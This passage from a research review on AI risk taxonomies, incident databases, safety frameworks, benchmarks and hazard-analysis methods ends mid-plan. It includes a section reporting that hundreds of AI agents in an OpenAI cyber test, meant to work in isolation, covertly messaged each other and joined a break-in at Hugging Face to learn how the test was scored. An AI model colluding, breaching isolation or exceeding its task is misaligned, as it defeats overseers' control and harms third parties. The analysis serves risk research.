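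The choice of taxonomy made a bigger difference. Rao and colleagues also sorted the developers' risks with a taxonomy from Google DeepMind that has no category for failures of the AI system itself. Risks that fit no other category ended up under "representation and toxicity", which grew to over 62 per cent of the risks. A reader who saw only that version could conclude that developers worried mostly about unfair or offensive output.

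### How far people agree about an incident

People also disagree about overlapping categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how organisations and others responded to incidents, for example by withdrawing a feature or going to court. Two people independently labelled 300 records, choosing up to five of 32 kinds of response for each. The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both people chose by the number chosen by at least one of them. If one person chooses "court action" and "compensation" and the other chooses "court action" and "investigation", the index is 1/3.

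Across all the records, the index was 0.66, and the two people chose identical sets of labels for only 27 per cent. The language model's labels were closer to each person's (0.76 and 0.81) than the two people's labels were to each other. The model evidently sorts records much as people do, but all three worked from the same instructions, so they could make the same mistakes.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) found similar agreement on AI security incidents. Three of the taxonomy's designers tagged five incidents, and their agreement with one another averaged 0.71. ChatGPT's agreement with them was lower, at about 0.55.

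Agreement can be much higher when the categories are few and technical. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures in a service that runs AI models into four root causes, using a written rulebook. On a sample of 31, their kappa, the measure of agreement used in the warfarin study, was 0.89. (Popchanovska and colleagues' two annotators had a kappa of 0.76.)

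In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta agreed on all 20 incidents they both labelled. The small sample limits what this shows, because two people who agree 86 per cent of the time would still match on all 20 about once in 20 attempts. Some of the cases were also ambiguous. When a chatbot invented legal citations, the coders could have labelled the incident by its cause (the model made something up) or its consequence (legal liability). Both chose the consequence, but another pair might not have.

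Annotators can also agree because they have seen the same earlier labels. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) recommends that annotators consult the labels on similar past incidents when a report lacks technical detail, which is sensible because news reports rarely explain how a system failed. But a wrong label on one incident could then spread to similar ones, making the labels look more consistent.

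### Why incident records are not a neutral standard

Most public incident records start with a news report. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and warn that the press may over-report sensational subjects such as deepfakes. Companies have little reason to publicise problems they find in testing, and some employees and students hide their use of AI. Popchanovska and colleagues suggest that responses to incidents are also reported unevenly, because lawsuits are public but engineers can fix a fault without telling anyone.

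Slow harms are missing for a different reason. The two databases Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and one requires the event to be sudden. If artists gradually lose work over five years, the databases may never record it. These definitions therefore partly explain the 4 per cent share for socioeconomic and environmental harms. Rao and colleagues accept that researchers may be right to give these harms more attention.

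Databases also differ in what they count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. Nobody has settled when repeated failures count as one incident or many, so a hiring program that unfairly rejects 10,000 people could count as one incident, while ten deepfake scams with one victim each could count as ten.

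Coders sometimes also have to assume that harm occurred. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was the wrong decision, so they coded the incident as if it was. They also recorded at most two harms per incident, keeping the most severe.

The mix of incidents also changes over time. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's timeline, the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving poor capability or robustness fell. Programs that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of reported incidents. Li and colleagues, who looked only at generative AI, linked 198 of their 499 incidents (40 per cent) to malicious use, nearly twice the share that Rao and colleagues found for AI of all kinds. A developer's list that matched the incidents of 2021 well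 could therefore be a poor match for those of 2025.

Researchers often sort incidents with the same taxonomies that they want to test, as Rao and colleagues did, so the comparison can't reveal harms that the taxonomy omits. For example, when a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers, the incident was classified under AI system failures because no domain covers physical injury.

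Researchers can find missing categories only if they let themselves add new ones. Li and colleagues started from earlier taxonomies but added "overburdening ecosystems" after reading about magazines that had to close their submission pages because they received too many AI-written stories. They found 26 incidents of this kind. Popchanovska and colleagues added nine kinds of response to the 23 that an MIT team had compiled from published frameworks. The additions received between 37 and 42 per cent of the labels, depending on the database. Some only subdivide existing categories, but the original list had no separate heading for lawsuits or for companies that deny responsibility. The MIT team was collecting ways to reduce risk, so it had little reason to include denial.

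### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, the platform that hosts the model cards. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly seeking information about how the test was scored.

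Some taxonomies already had a category for this. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) had covered collusion between AI agents 17 months earlier, and the MIT repository had a multi-agent heading by December 2025. In February 2026, Campbell's *Moltbook, Agent Collectives, and the AI Risk Matrix* called groups of agents a "distinct and underdeveloped category" of risk. The closest match was *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (May 2026), which described agents that coordinate to get around the safety constraints on each individual agent. But few of the frameworks in the MIT repository list multi-agent risks, so an analyst who picked one at random would probably have had no heading for them.

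An analyst with the right taxonomy could still have failed to foresee the break-in. "Collusion" seems a good description of it now, but before July an analyst could just as well have taken the word to mean shopping bots that fix prices. An analyst who reached a multi-agent heading might also have marked it "not applicable", because the agents in this test were meant to have no contact with one another. A HAZOP team could have found the hazard by applying the guideword "no" to "isolation", but the need to examine isolation is obvious only to someone who knows that it failed.

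Even people who knew about the break-in underestimated how much the agents had coordinated. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she first assumed a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several others. She had also read that agents were leaving one another notes, but thought this might be a garbled account of something routine. She could have learned from a taxonomy heading that agents might collude, but not that hundreds of them would do so within days.

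The investigation covered what the agents did, so it can't show whether OpenAI's staff had considered beforehand that the agents might coordinate, or which list, if any, they used. They may have overlooked the hazard, or thought of it and judged it unlikely. A taxonomy with a multi-agent heading would have helped more if they had overlooked it.

The case may also be left out of later counts of multi-agent incidents. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* still describes the 23-category version of the MIT taxonomy, which had no multi-agent heading. If coders there use that version, they will have to file the break-in under another heading, such as security attacks.

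Before July 2026, a list drawn only from recorded harms would have given analysts little reason to think about agents working together. When researchers list many risks of some kind but the databases hold few incidents, the counts alone don't show whether the researchers are worrying too much or the incidents haven't happened yet.

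## Evaluation checklists, benchmarks and developers' safety frameworks

Testing can reveal a hazard before it harms anyone, but developers don't test for every hazard on researchers' lists. The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, policies that name a few severe risks and set out how the company will test for them and what it will do if a model becomes too capable. Each named risk gets a definition, tests, a threshold and a place in the company's reports, while other risks may get none of these, even if everyone at the company has heard of them.

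### From a named risk to a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three "Tracked Categories" of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the highest cybersecurity level, Critical, if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach that level and needed stronger safeguards for release.

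Deciding whether test results meet a threshold still takes judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of a nonprofit's review of AI companies, notes that OpenAI's thresholds are mostly qualitative and that the framework does not clearly map them to particular tests. The framework gave staff a threshold to debate, but they had to decide which results showed that Astra had crossed it.

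Naming a risk can also create a legal duty. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. This gives companies a reason to name fewer risks, because they can't violate commitments that their frameworks leave out. Their choices can also influence regulation. GovAI, a research organisation, writes in its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

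The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 measured hacking, a capability that OpenAI's safety framework tracked, but coordination among agents was not one of the framework's three tracked categories. The next month, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework.

### Five categories with no questions

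Companies often report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well six benchmarks match the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies that bear on severe risks. The researchers used a language model to sort 194,955 questions into these 22 categories, allowing more than one category per question. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts (kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies).

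| Category in the EU code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state invented facts) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
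| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The top figure is inflated. Most of those questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They count as tests for hallucination because a wrong answer to a factual question could be a hallucination, but it could equally result from missing information.

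The low figures reflect gaps in these six benchmarks, not necessarily in developers' testing. Prandi and colleagues chose mainly general benchmarks that companies commonly report, and left out confidential tests by outside specialists. Their own survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic had used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which were not among the six. OpenAI also did not base its judgement of Astra on 31 questions about cyberattacks. Exam-style benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting collusion between AI systems because they test one model at a time. All six benchmarks are also older than the EU code, so the counts can't be used to tell whether the code has changed what companies test.

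The figures for manipulation depend on what counts as part of it. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 per cent, are about manipulating, persuading or deceiving people. But Prandi and colleagues also treated hallucination, bias, misalignment and the handling of images and sound as components of harmful manipulation, which raised its coverage to 88.2 per cent. Nearly all of that coverage comes from questions about facts and stereotypes, and a model could do well on those and still be dangerously good at persuading people.

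### Benchmarks for known and unknown risks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks that people had designed specifically for safety. They sorted them by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand it:

| Kind of risk | Meaning | Example of a test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | People expect the risk and have seen how it occurs | Fixed questions that check for familiar stereotypes | 170 |
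| Known unknowns | People expect the risk but don't fully understand it | Software that searches for new ways around a model's safeguards | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Researchers have documented the problem, but safety testers rarely look for it | Situations unlike those in the model's training data | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Nobody has foreseen the problem | Several models interact, and researchers watch what happens | 2 |

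Yu and colleagues see this imbalance as a source of blind spots. Part of the imbalance arises because a benchmark's designer has to know in advance what a bad answer looks like in order to score answers automatically, so benchmarks for unforeseen problems are likely to be rare. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly stated the limits of their coverage, which is an easier fault to correct.

How a taxonomy divides risks can also affect benchmark scores. AIR-Bench takes its categories from AIR 2024. If a benchmark weighted each of these categories equally, discrimination and privacy would count for more than other subjects because AIR 2024 splits them into so many categories.

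Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each category by how often people make requests of that kind. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 95 per cent of hateful requests and 81 per cent of violent or extremist ones. In real conversations, about 0.14 per cent of requests are hateful and 0.79 per cent are violent or extremist. Multiplying these shares by the proportion the model did not refuse gives about 7 hateful answers and 153 violent or extremist answers per 100,000 requests. (Yu and colleagues print a figure more than seven times higher for violence and extremism, but it doesn't follow from their formula.) The weighting makes common problems more visible, but it could hide a rare request that would do enormous damage, and it doesn't help analysts notice a category that nobody has listed.

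### Four treatments of manipulation

Safety frameworks and the EU code differ in which risks they name. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and the EU code. OpenAI's "research categories" are risks for which it is still developing tests.

| Risk area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
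|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Threshold | Always assessed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research category | Threshold | Always assessed |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Tracked | Threshold | Always assessed |
| AI that automates research | Threshold | Tracked, as self-improvement | Threshold | A listed capability, but not one of the four main risks |
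| Loss of control | Threshold, for sabotage by misaligned AI | Research categories | Covered | Always assessed |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Outside the framework | Exploratory threshold | Always assessed |

A company that leaves a risk out of one policy may still address it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for instance, has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company covers them in a separate document that it wrote to comply with the law.

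OpenAI's first safety framework tracked persuasion, and would have rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with the subject through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company is now likely to notice a problem later, because a capability test can reveal a persuasive model before release, whereas an investigation of misuse starts after somebody has used the model.

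OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet its criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that the company considers a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Stelling and colleagues object that OpenAI does not explain which criteria the excluded risks fail. Persuasion may fail the last one, since propaganda usually works gradually and other people can answer it, but that is a guess. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that much of the response to persuasion has to come from society, but argues that OpenAI should still track it.

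Google DeepMind, by contrast, added an exploratory threshold for manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates to 22 September 2025. The company had already released Gemini 2.5 Pro by then. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) gives threshold results for that model on weapons, cyberattacks and machine learning research, but not manipulation. This is what one would expect if developers choose tests from their frameworks' lists. But it is only one model, and the company may have tested for manipulation without reporting the results in this form. A stronger check would be to count the persuasion tests in OpenAI's model reports before and after April 2025.

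Anthropic's legal compliance document suggests that outside rules can add a category to a developer's list of risks. When Anthropic announced the document in December 2025, its summary of the risks did not include manipulation, but a later summary does. The EU code may be the reason, because it requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). But Anthropic has not said so, and the first summary may just have been incomplete.

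### What testers are told to look for

In red-teaming, people or AI agents try to make a model misbehave. Testers can follow up whatever they find, so red-teaming is less rigid than a benchmark, but somebody still tells them what to look for. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish open-ended red-teaming from tests of one domain, and note that a team's make-up and instructions affect which risks it covers.

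Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested the influence of instructions directly. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions only asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and supplied a taxonomy of its subtypes. They then took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three domains from the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues: autonomy, physical and psychological harm. Each version named either the whole domain, a narrower category within it, or one specific harm. An AI attacker used the resulting 45 sets of instructions against five models, producing 20,812 usable results.

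More specific instructions sometimes made the attacker less successful. For autonomy harms, the success rate fell from 19.2 per cent with the broadest instructions to 15.3 per cent with the most specific. For physical harms it fell from 14.6 to 12.5 per cent, perhaps because naming a well-known danger makes a model more likely to refuse. For psychological harms, the rate was 20.7 per cent with the broadest instructions, 16.0 per cent with the intermediate ones and 22.7 per cent with the most specific. Changing the domain altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31).

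Instructions with examples of harmful behaviour had a higher success rate than those without (21.7 per cent against 14.4 per cent), and instructions that defined harm had a lower rate than those that didn't (15.1 per cent against 18.7 per cent). These two results are much less secure, because examples and definitions varied only between the five original texts, and any other difference between those texts could explain the gaps.

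Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "a design decision, not a discovery", and that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms it never told anyone to look for. The second point is sound, but it rests more on logic than on their results. They measured how often attacks succeeded, not whether an attacker looking for physical harm missed psychological harm it would otherwise have found. To measure that, they could give some attackers no domain and have judges sort every harmful answer by type. Studying human testers would take a separate experiment.

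### Looking for risks that are not on the list

In a December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company commits to a process for identifying risks that nobody has yet recognised. Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent on it, where 10 per cent means that the framework barely mentions the subject.

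To score higher, a company would have had to commit to looking for new categories of risk, or new ways for harm to arise, and describe how. The assessors mainly had open-ended red-teaming in mind. Amazon and G42, an Abu Dhabi-based company, indicated that red-teaming might uncover new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none of them described a deliberate search.

Most companies test for dangerous capabilities, but only within set categories, which earned them little credit on the criterion. A team that tests a model's hacking skills may discover a new kind of attack, but it has no reason to check whether the model encourages a troubled user's delusions. Nine of the 12 companies monitored only two to four risk areas, and most did not explain their selection.

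The scores measure written commitments rather than practice, because Stelling and colleagues gave credit only for what was in a company's framework. Anthropic's description of open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, for example, did not count. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. The current version requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and state its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Outsiders can use those criteria to challenge an omission.

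The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to follow a structured process for identifying severe risks beyond the four always on the list. Their evaluations should also include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours". But the stated purpose of that testing is to improve understanding of "the systemic risk", which suggests that testers would search within a risk category the developer has already chosen. If companies read it that way, a tester might find a surprising route to a cyberattack but have no time set aside to look for other kinds of risk.

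### The case for a fixed list

A fixed test makes results comparable. If a company puts the same 500 questions to two successive models and the number of harmful answers rises from 20 to 60, the second model is probably worse in that respect. But if a different team tests each model and chooses what to try, the same rise might mean only that the second team was more skilled. Feffer and colleagues advise companies to publish, or at least describe, their red-teaming instructions, because a success rate means little without them.

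Written categories and thresholds also let outsiders see when a company lowers its standards, which a general promise to look out for danger would not. The AI company xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues, and the final version of August 2025 no longer contained those thresholds.

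Regulators also need definite requirements to enforce. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers should have to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four risks: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own development. An agency could check whether a company had tested for all four, but the company could pass that check without testing for other risks, such as manipulation.

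Tests of dangerous capabilities also take specialists and computing time, so a company that tests for 20 risks may do none of the tests well. Anthropic says it focuses its policy on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. Even within the category of automated research, where its threshold mentions energy, robotics and weapons development, it evaluates only AI research for now, partly because that is easier to assess.

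However, choosing risks that are easy to assess can make an omission last. Cohere, another AI developer, left self-replicating AI out of its framework because it considered the research methods immature, and OpenAI tracks only risks it can measure. Researchers have less reason to develop ways of measuring a risk that no company tracks. OpenAI's research categories are a sensible response to this problem, because staff develop tests for risks that do not yet qualify for tracking. But OpenAI did not move persuasion into these categories when it dropped it from the tracked list.

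## Combining and rotating lists

A company can keep a fixed list to compare successive models and still search for hazards in other ways. Analysts can write down their own ideas before seeing the list, split into groups with different lists, or change the list for the next review. Researchers have tested some of these practices on real systems or realistic plans. The evidence for others comes from experiments on memory and judgement, and some are supported by argument alone.

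### Thinking alone first

The easiest change is to have each analyst list hazards privately before anyone speaks or hands out a list. Examples on the list then can't block ideas the analyst has already written down, and the first speaker can't set the direction for everyone else. Good evidence supports working alone. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) cites a 1991 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies and found that people produce fewer unique ideas when they brainstorm in groups than when they brainstorm individually. The case for writing down hazards before reading the list is more speculative, because it comes from memory experiments and not from trials with hazard analysts.

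This takes perhaps half an hour, plus the time to remove duplicates. Analysts who start with a private list may stick closely to it, as University of Michigan students did with their own first designs, so they may still need something to prompt them to look beyond it.

### A second group, a second list or a second role

Pooling the two groups' findings at the warfarin clinic would have given between 103 and 117 risks, depending on how strictly the risks are matched. The group that found more risks had only 72. This is a strong reason to use a second group, but not necessarily a second list, because two groups that both used FMEA on another healthcare process also had few risks in common.

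A different list should help most when the first one has blind spots. *Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, describes trials by Suokas in which analysts could not easily identify some hazards with some techniques. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, so an expert is not a safe substitute for a second group.

A second group roughly doubles the hours of work, which may be why few organisations combine methods. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method and 12 used two.

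Assigning viewpoints takes fewer resources, because one team can divide the roles among its members. But the experiments on software documents had mixed results, and Regnell and colleagues found no significant difference between roles. Playing a role may not be enough, because an engineer who pretends to be a blind customer still lacks that customer's experience. Inviting a blind customer would probably help more, though none of these experiments tested that.

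### Imagining that the system has already failed

In a premortem, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down possible reasons alone, and the team then takes turns reading them out until all of them are recorded. Treating the failure as certain is supposed to make people explain it instead of debating whether it could happen. It also lets them criticise the plan without seeming disloyal.

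Advocates of the premortem often cite a 30 per cent improvement in people's ability to correctly identify reasons for an event when they imagine it has already occurred. Klein made this claim in a 2007 article describing the method. But Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the 1989 experiment behind the figure counted the reasons people gave without assessing their quality, so the extra reasons may not have included any good ones.

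Gallop's trial in *How to Catch a Black Swan* comes closer to hazard analysis. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. They had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. Experts judged the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at identifying the serious risks people had missed in the historical case behind the scenario.

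This is good evidence that the premortem can change what people find, although it comes from about 20 teams and a single scenario. If the premortem teams wrote their reasons alone first, as Klein recommends, that step could explain part of their advantage.

Most other studies measured confidence. In one that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an influenza outbreak, and a premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. Keysor and colleagues found a similar drop among students assessing a plan for responding to a security breach. Neither result shows that a less confident team would find more hazards, though it might search for longer.

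Premortems may also lead people to overlook their own part in a failure. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, asked 2,345 people to predict sports results, set health goals or solve anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident but put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, especially compared with people who imagined succeeding. They were no more likely to take action to improve their results. These people were thinking about their own performance, not assessing a product, but a company's staff might similarly write "hackers" and "a careless customer" before "we cut the review team". A leader could ask for some reasons that involve the company's own decisions, but nobody in these studies tried that.

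### Filling out the catch-all and rewording the headings

A team can make its catch-all category more useful by writing specific hazards under it. Generating further causes improved managers' estimates in Dubé-Rioux and Russo's experiment, but it is an extrapolation to say that this would also uncover new hazards. Setting a fixed quota, such as five hazards that fit no other entry, seems better than asking "anything else?", because a tired team can just answer no. But people may invent weak entries to meet the quota.

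The catch-all can also hold hazards that don't fit the method, such as the concern that the warfarin clinic's FMEA group "parked" about patients' understanding. Potts and colleagues advise teams to work with "fuzzy boundaries", which means recording issues that seem out of scope and regularly checking whether the scope should change.

Another option is to rewrite the headings for the place where people will use the system. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, take this idea from anthropologists who study how communities adapt human rights to local life. Specialists can translate a heading into local terms, but Kennedy and Vargas Campos want the community to decide what the heading covers.

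In their example, Kennedy and Vargas Campos turn "misinformation harms" into "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms" for schools. The general definition focuses on people's false beliefs. The school version also covers a student who fails a class because an AI system marked the answers wrongly, and the resulting strain between student and teacher. They add that teachers would probably be blamed for such failures.

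A teacher might think of bad marking more easily with the second heading. But Kennedy and Vargas Campos argue for the method without testing it, and their example is a plausible result, not one from a particular school. Rewording also takes time, money and trained researchers, and some communities may refuse to take part because earlier research harmed them. In a simple trial, researchers could give half of a group of teachers the general headings and the other half the reworded ones, then compare the harms each half lists for the same tutoring program.

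### When a repeated HAZOP finds less

Safety teams in the process industry repeat their studies every few years, so they can change the method between reviews. Kenny (2019), in *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards*, reports that ExxonMobil found fewer medium and higher risks each time it repeated a HAZOP on the same refinery unit. Its Fawley site in England therefore began alternating full HAZOPs with a "Delta HAZOP", in which the team examines what has changed since the last study.

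The decline could mean that few serious hazards were left, or that HAZOP teams had found most of what the method could find. Kenny favours the first explanation because the company had fixed most of the higher risks it found. Investigators also traced only two root causes of incidents to the site's risk assessment system in 2017 and 2018. That is reassuring about common failures, but two years of data provide little evidence about an accident that might happen once in a century.

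The Delta HAZOP at first appears to support the second explanation, because it uncovered eight medium risks. The team had noticed many near-miss reports about alarms that warn when a tall tower is overfilling, a fault that led to the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. The worst alarm had gone off 14 times since the previous risk assessment. Problems with the steam supply were causing more shutdowns, and therefore more restarts, when overfilling was most likely. The team raised the estimated frequency about tenfold, which moved the risk from low to medium. This counted as eight risks because the unit had eight similar towers.

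But the earlier HAZOP had already identified the hazard. The Delta team found that the hazard's rating was out of date. It found this partly because the plant had changed and partly because it looked at alarm records. Another full HAZOP might have reached the same conclusion if its team had examined those records. The case is good evidence for reviewing changes and operating data, but it doesn't show whether HAZOP teams had been overlooking hazards.

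Several new teams could study a unit that has been through three HAZOPs, some using HAZOP again and others using STPA. They would count only hazards that existed during the last study. If all the teams found few, the serious hazards would probably be running out. If only the STPA teams found many more, HAZOP itself would be the likelier problem. If the new HAZOP teams also found many, the original teams may have grown used to the plant or relied too much on earlier worksheets.

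Alternating has practical advantages even without that answer. A Delta HAZOP takes longer to prepare but halves the review time. It produces about half as many comments, and ExxonMobil found that the extra comments from a full HAZOP often concern lower risks. However, a Delta team also misses problems that the previous team missed. Kenny therefore recommends a Delta HAZOP only after at least two full HAZOPs, and only if the site has resolved their findings and tracks changes.

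### Estimating what both groups missed

The overlap between two groups' lists gives an estimate of what both missed, by the same reasoning that biologists use to count fish. Suppose the first group finds n1 hazards, the second finds n2, and m appear on both lists. If the second list is a fair sample of all the hazards, the first group's share of that sample (m / n2) should match its share of the total (n1 / N). Rearranging gives

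N = n1 × n2 / m

The two groups found 61 and 72 risks in the warfarin clinic. If 30 risks were on both lists, the estimated total would be 61 × 72 / 30, or about 146. The groups would have found 61 + 72 − 30 = 103 different risks and missed about 43.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. An overlap of 30 treats the FMEA group's 14 partial matches as full ones. Stricter rules give very different answers:

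| Treatment of partial matches | Overlap | Estimated total | Found by either group | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as full matches | 30 | 146 | 103 | 43 |
| Count as half | 23 | 191 | 110 | 81 |
| Don't count | 16 | 275 | 117 | 158 |

Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated a total of 190. They used Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. This corrects a bias in small samples and gives an answer even when the lists have nothing in common.

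Shared cues distort the estimate too, because the groups no longer search independently. Suppose a system has 200 hazards and each group's list covers 100 of them. Each group finds half of the hazards on its list and a tenth of the others, which makes 60 in all. On average, the results would be:

| The two groups' lists | Overlap | Found by either group | Estimated total (true total: 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
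| Same list | 26 | 94 | 138 |
| Different lists, with 50 hazards in common | 18 | 102 | 200 |
| Different lists, with no hazards in common | 10 | 110 | 360 |

If the groups used the same list, they would estimate that they had missed 44 hazards when they had missed 106. If they used completely different lists, they would find the most hazards but greatly overestimate how many they had missed.

The formula also assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. If some are easier than others, both groups tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Groups may also share constraints as well as cues. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Two teams without access to a model's internal workings could agree closely and still miss the same bugs.

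In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) checked overlap estimates against documents with known numbers of defects, from 15 to 29 each. The estimates were generally too low, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, even the formula they recommend, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others, typically gave estimates that were 27 per cent too low.

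Rough estimates may still help a team decide whether to search again. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) found that, in simulated code reviews by two people, Chapman's formula led to better decisions than the usual practice of never repeating a review. A third list would also help, because statistical models can allow for dependence between searches, especially when there are more than two (National Academies, *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling*).

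### Two contractors, one piece of equipment

The UK Ministry of Defence has tried the overlap estimate on a real project. Caseley and colleagues compared the hazard records of two contractors competing to supply the same military equipment. Halfway through the assessment, the contractors had recorded 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common, which gives an estimated total of 67.5. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common, and the estimate had fallen to 46.9. Between them, the contractors had found 46, so it looked as if they had missed almost none.

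Caseley and colleagues suggest that the contractors' work had matured. That is possible, but a different safety auditor did the matching each time, and the second may have been more willing to count two entries as a match. One contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment, poor training and inadequate technical manuals, and an auditor could count that as one match, three or none. The contractors also worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP and checklists. The figure of 46.9 is therefore probably too low.

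Comparing the records was useful even without the estimate. One contractor had listed excessive vibration but not inadequate ventilation, and the other had done the reverse. At the end, the ministry told the winning contractor about hazards it might have missed.

In computer security, testers can also measure detection by planting flaws and counting how many their colleagues find. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes another method, in which one team leaves the flaws it finds unfixed so that a second team can look for them. It warns that the estimate may have little value if developers change the code too quickly. The same applies to a company that updates its AI agent every few weeks.

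### A two-day plan for a small team

Suppose the online shop gives two engineers, a complaint handler and a fraud investigator two days to examine its refund agent. The following plan is based on the evidence above and in earlier trials, but nobody has tested it as a whole, and the times are guesses.

On the first day, the team would:

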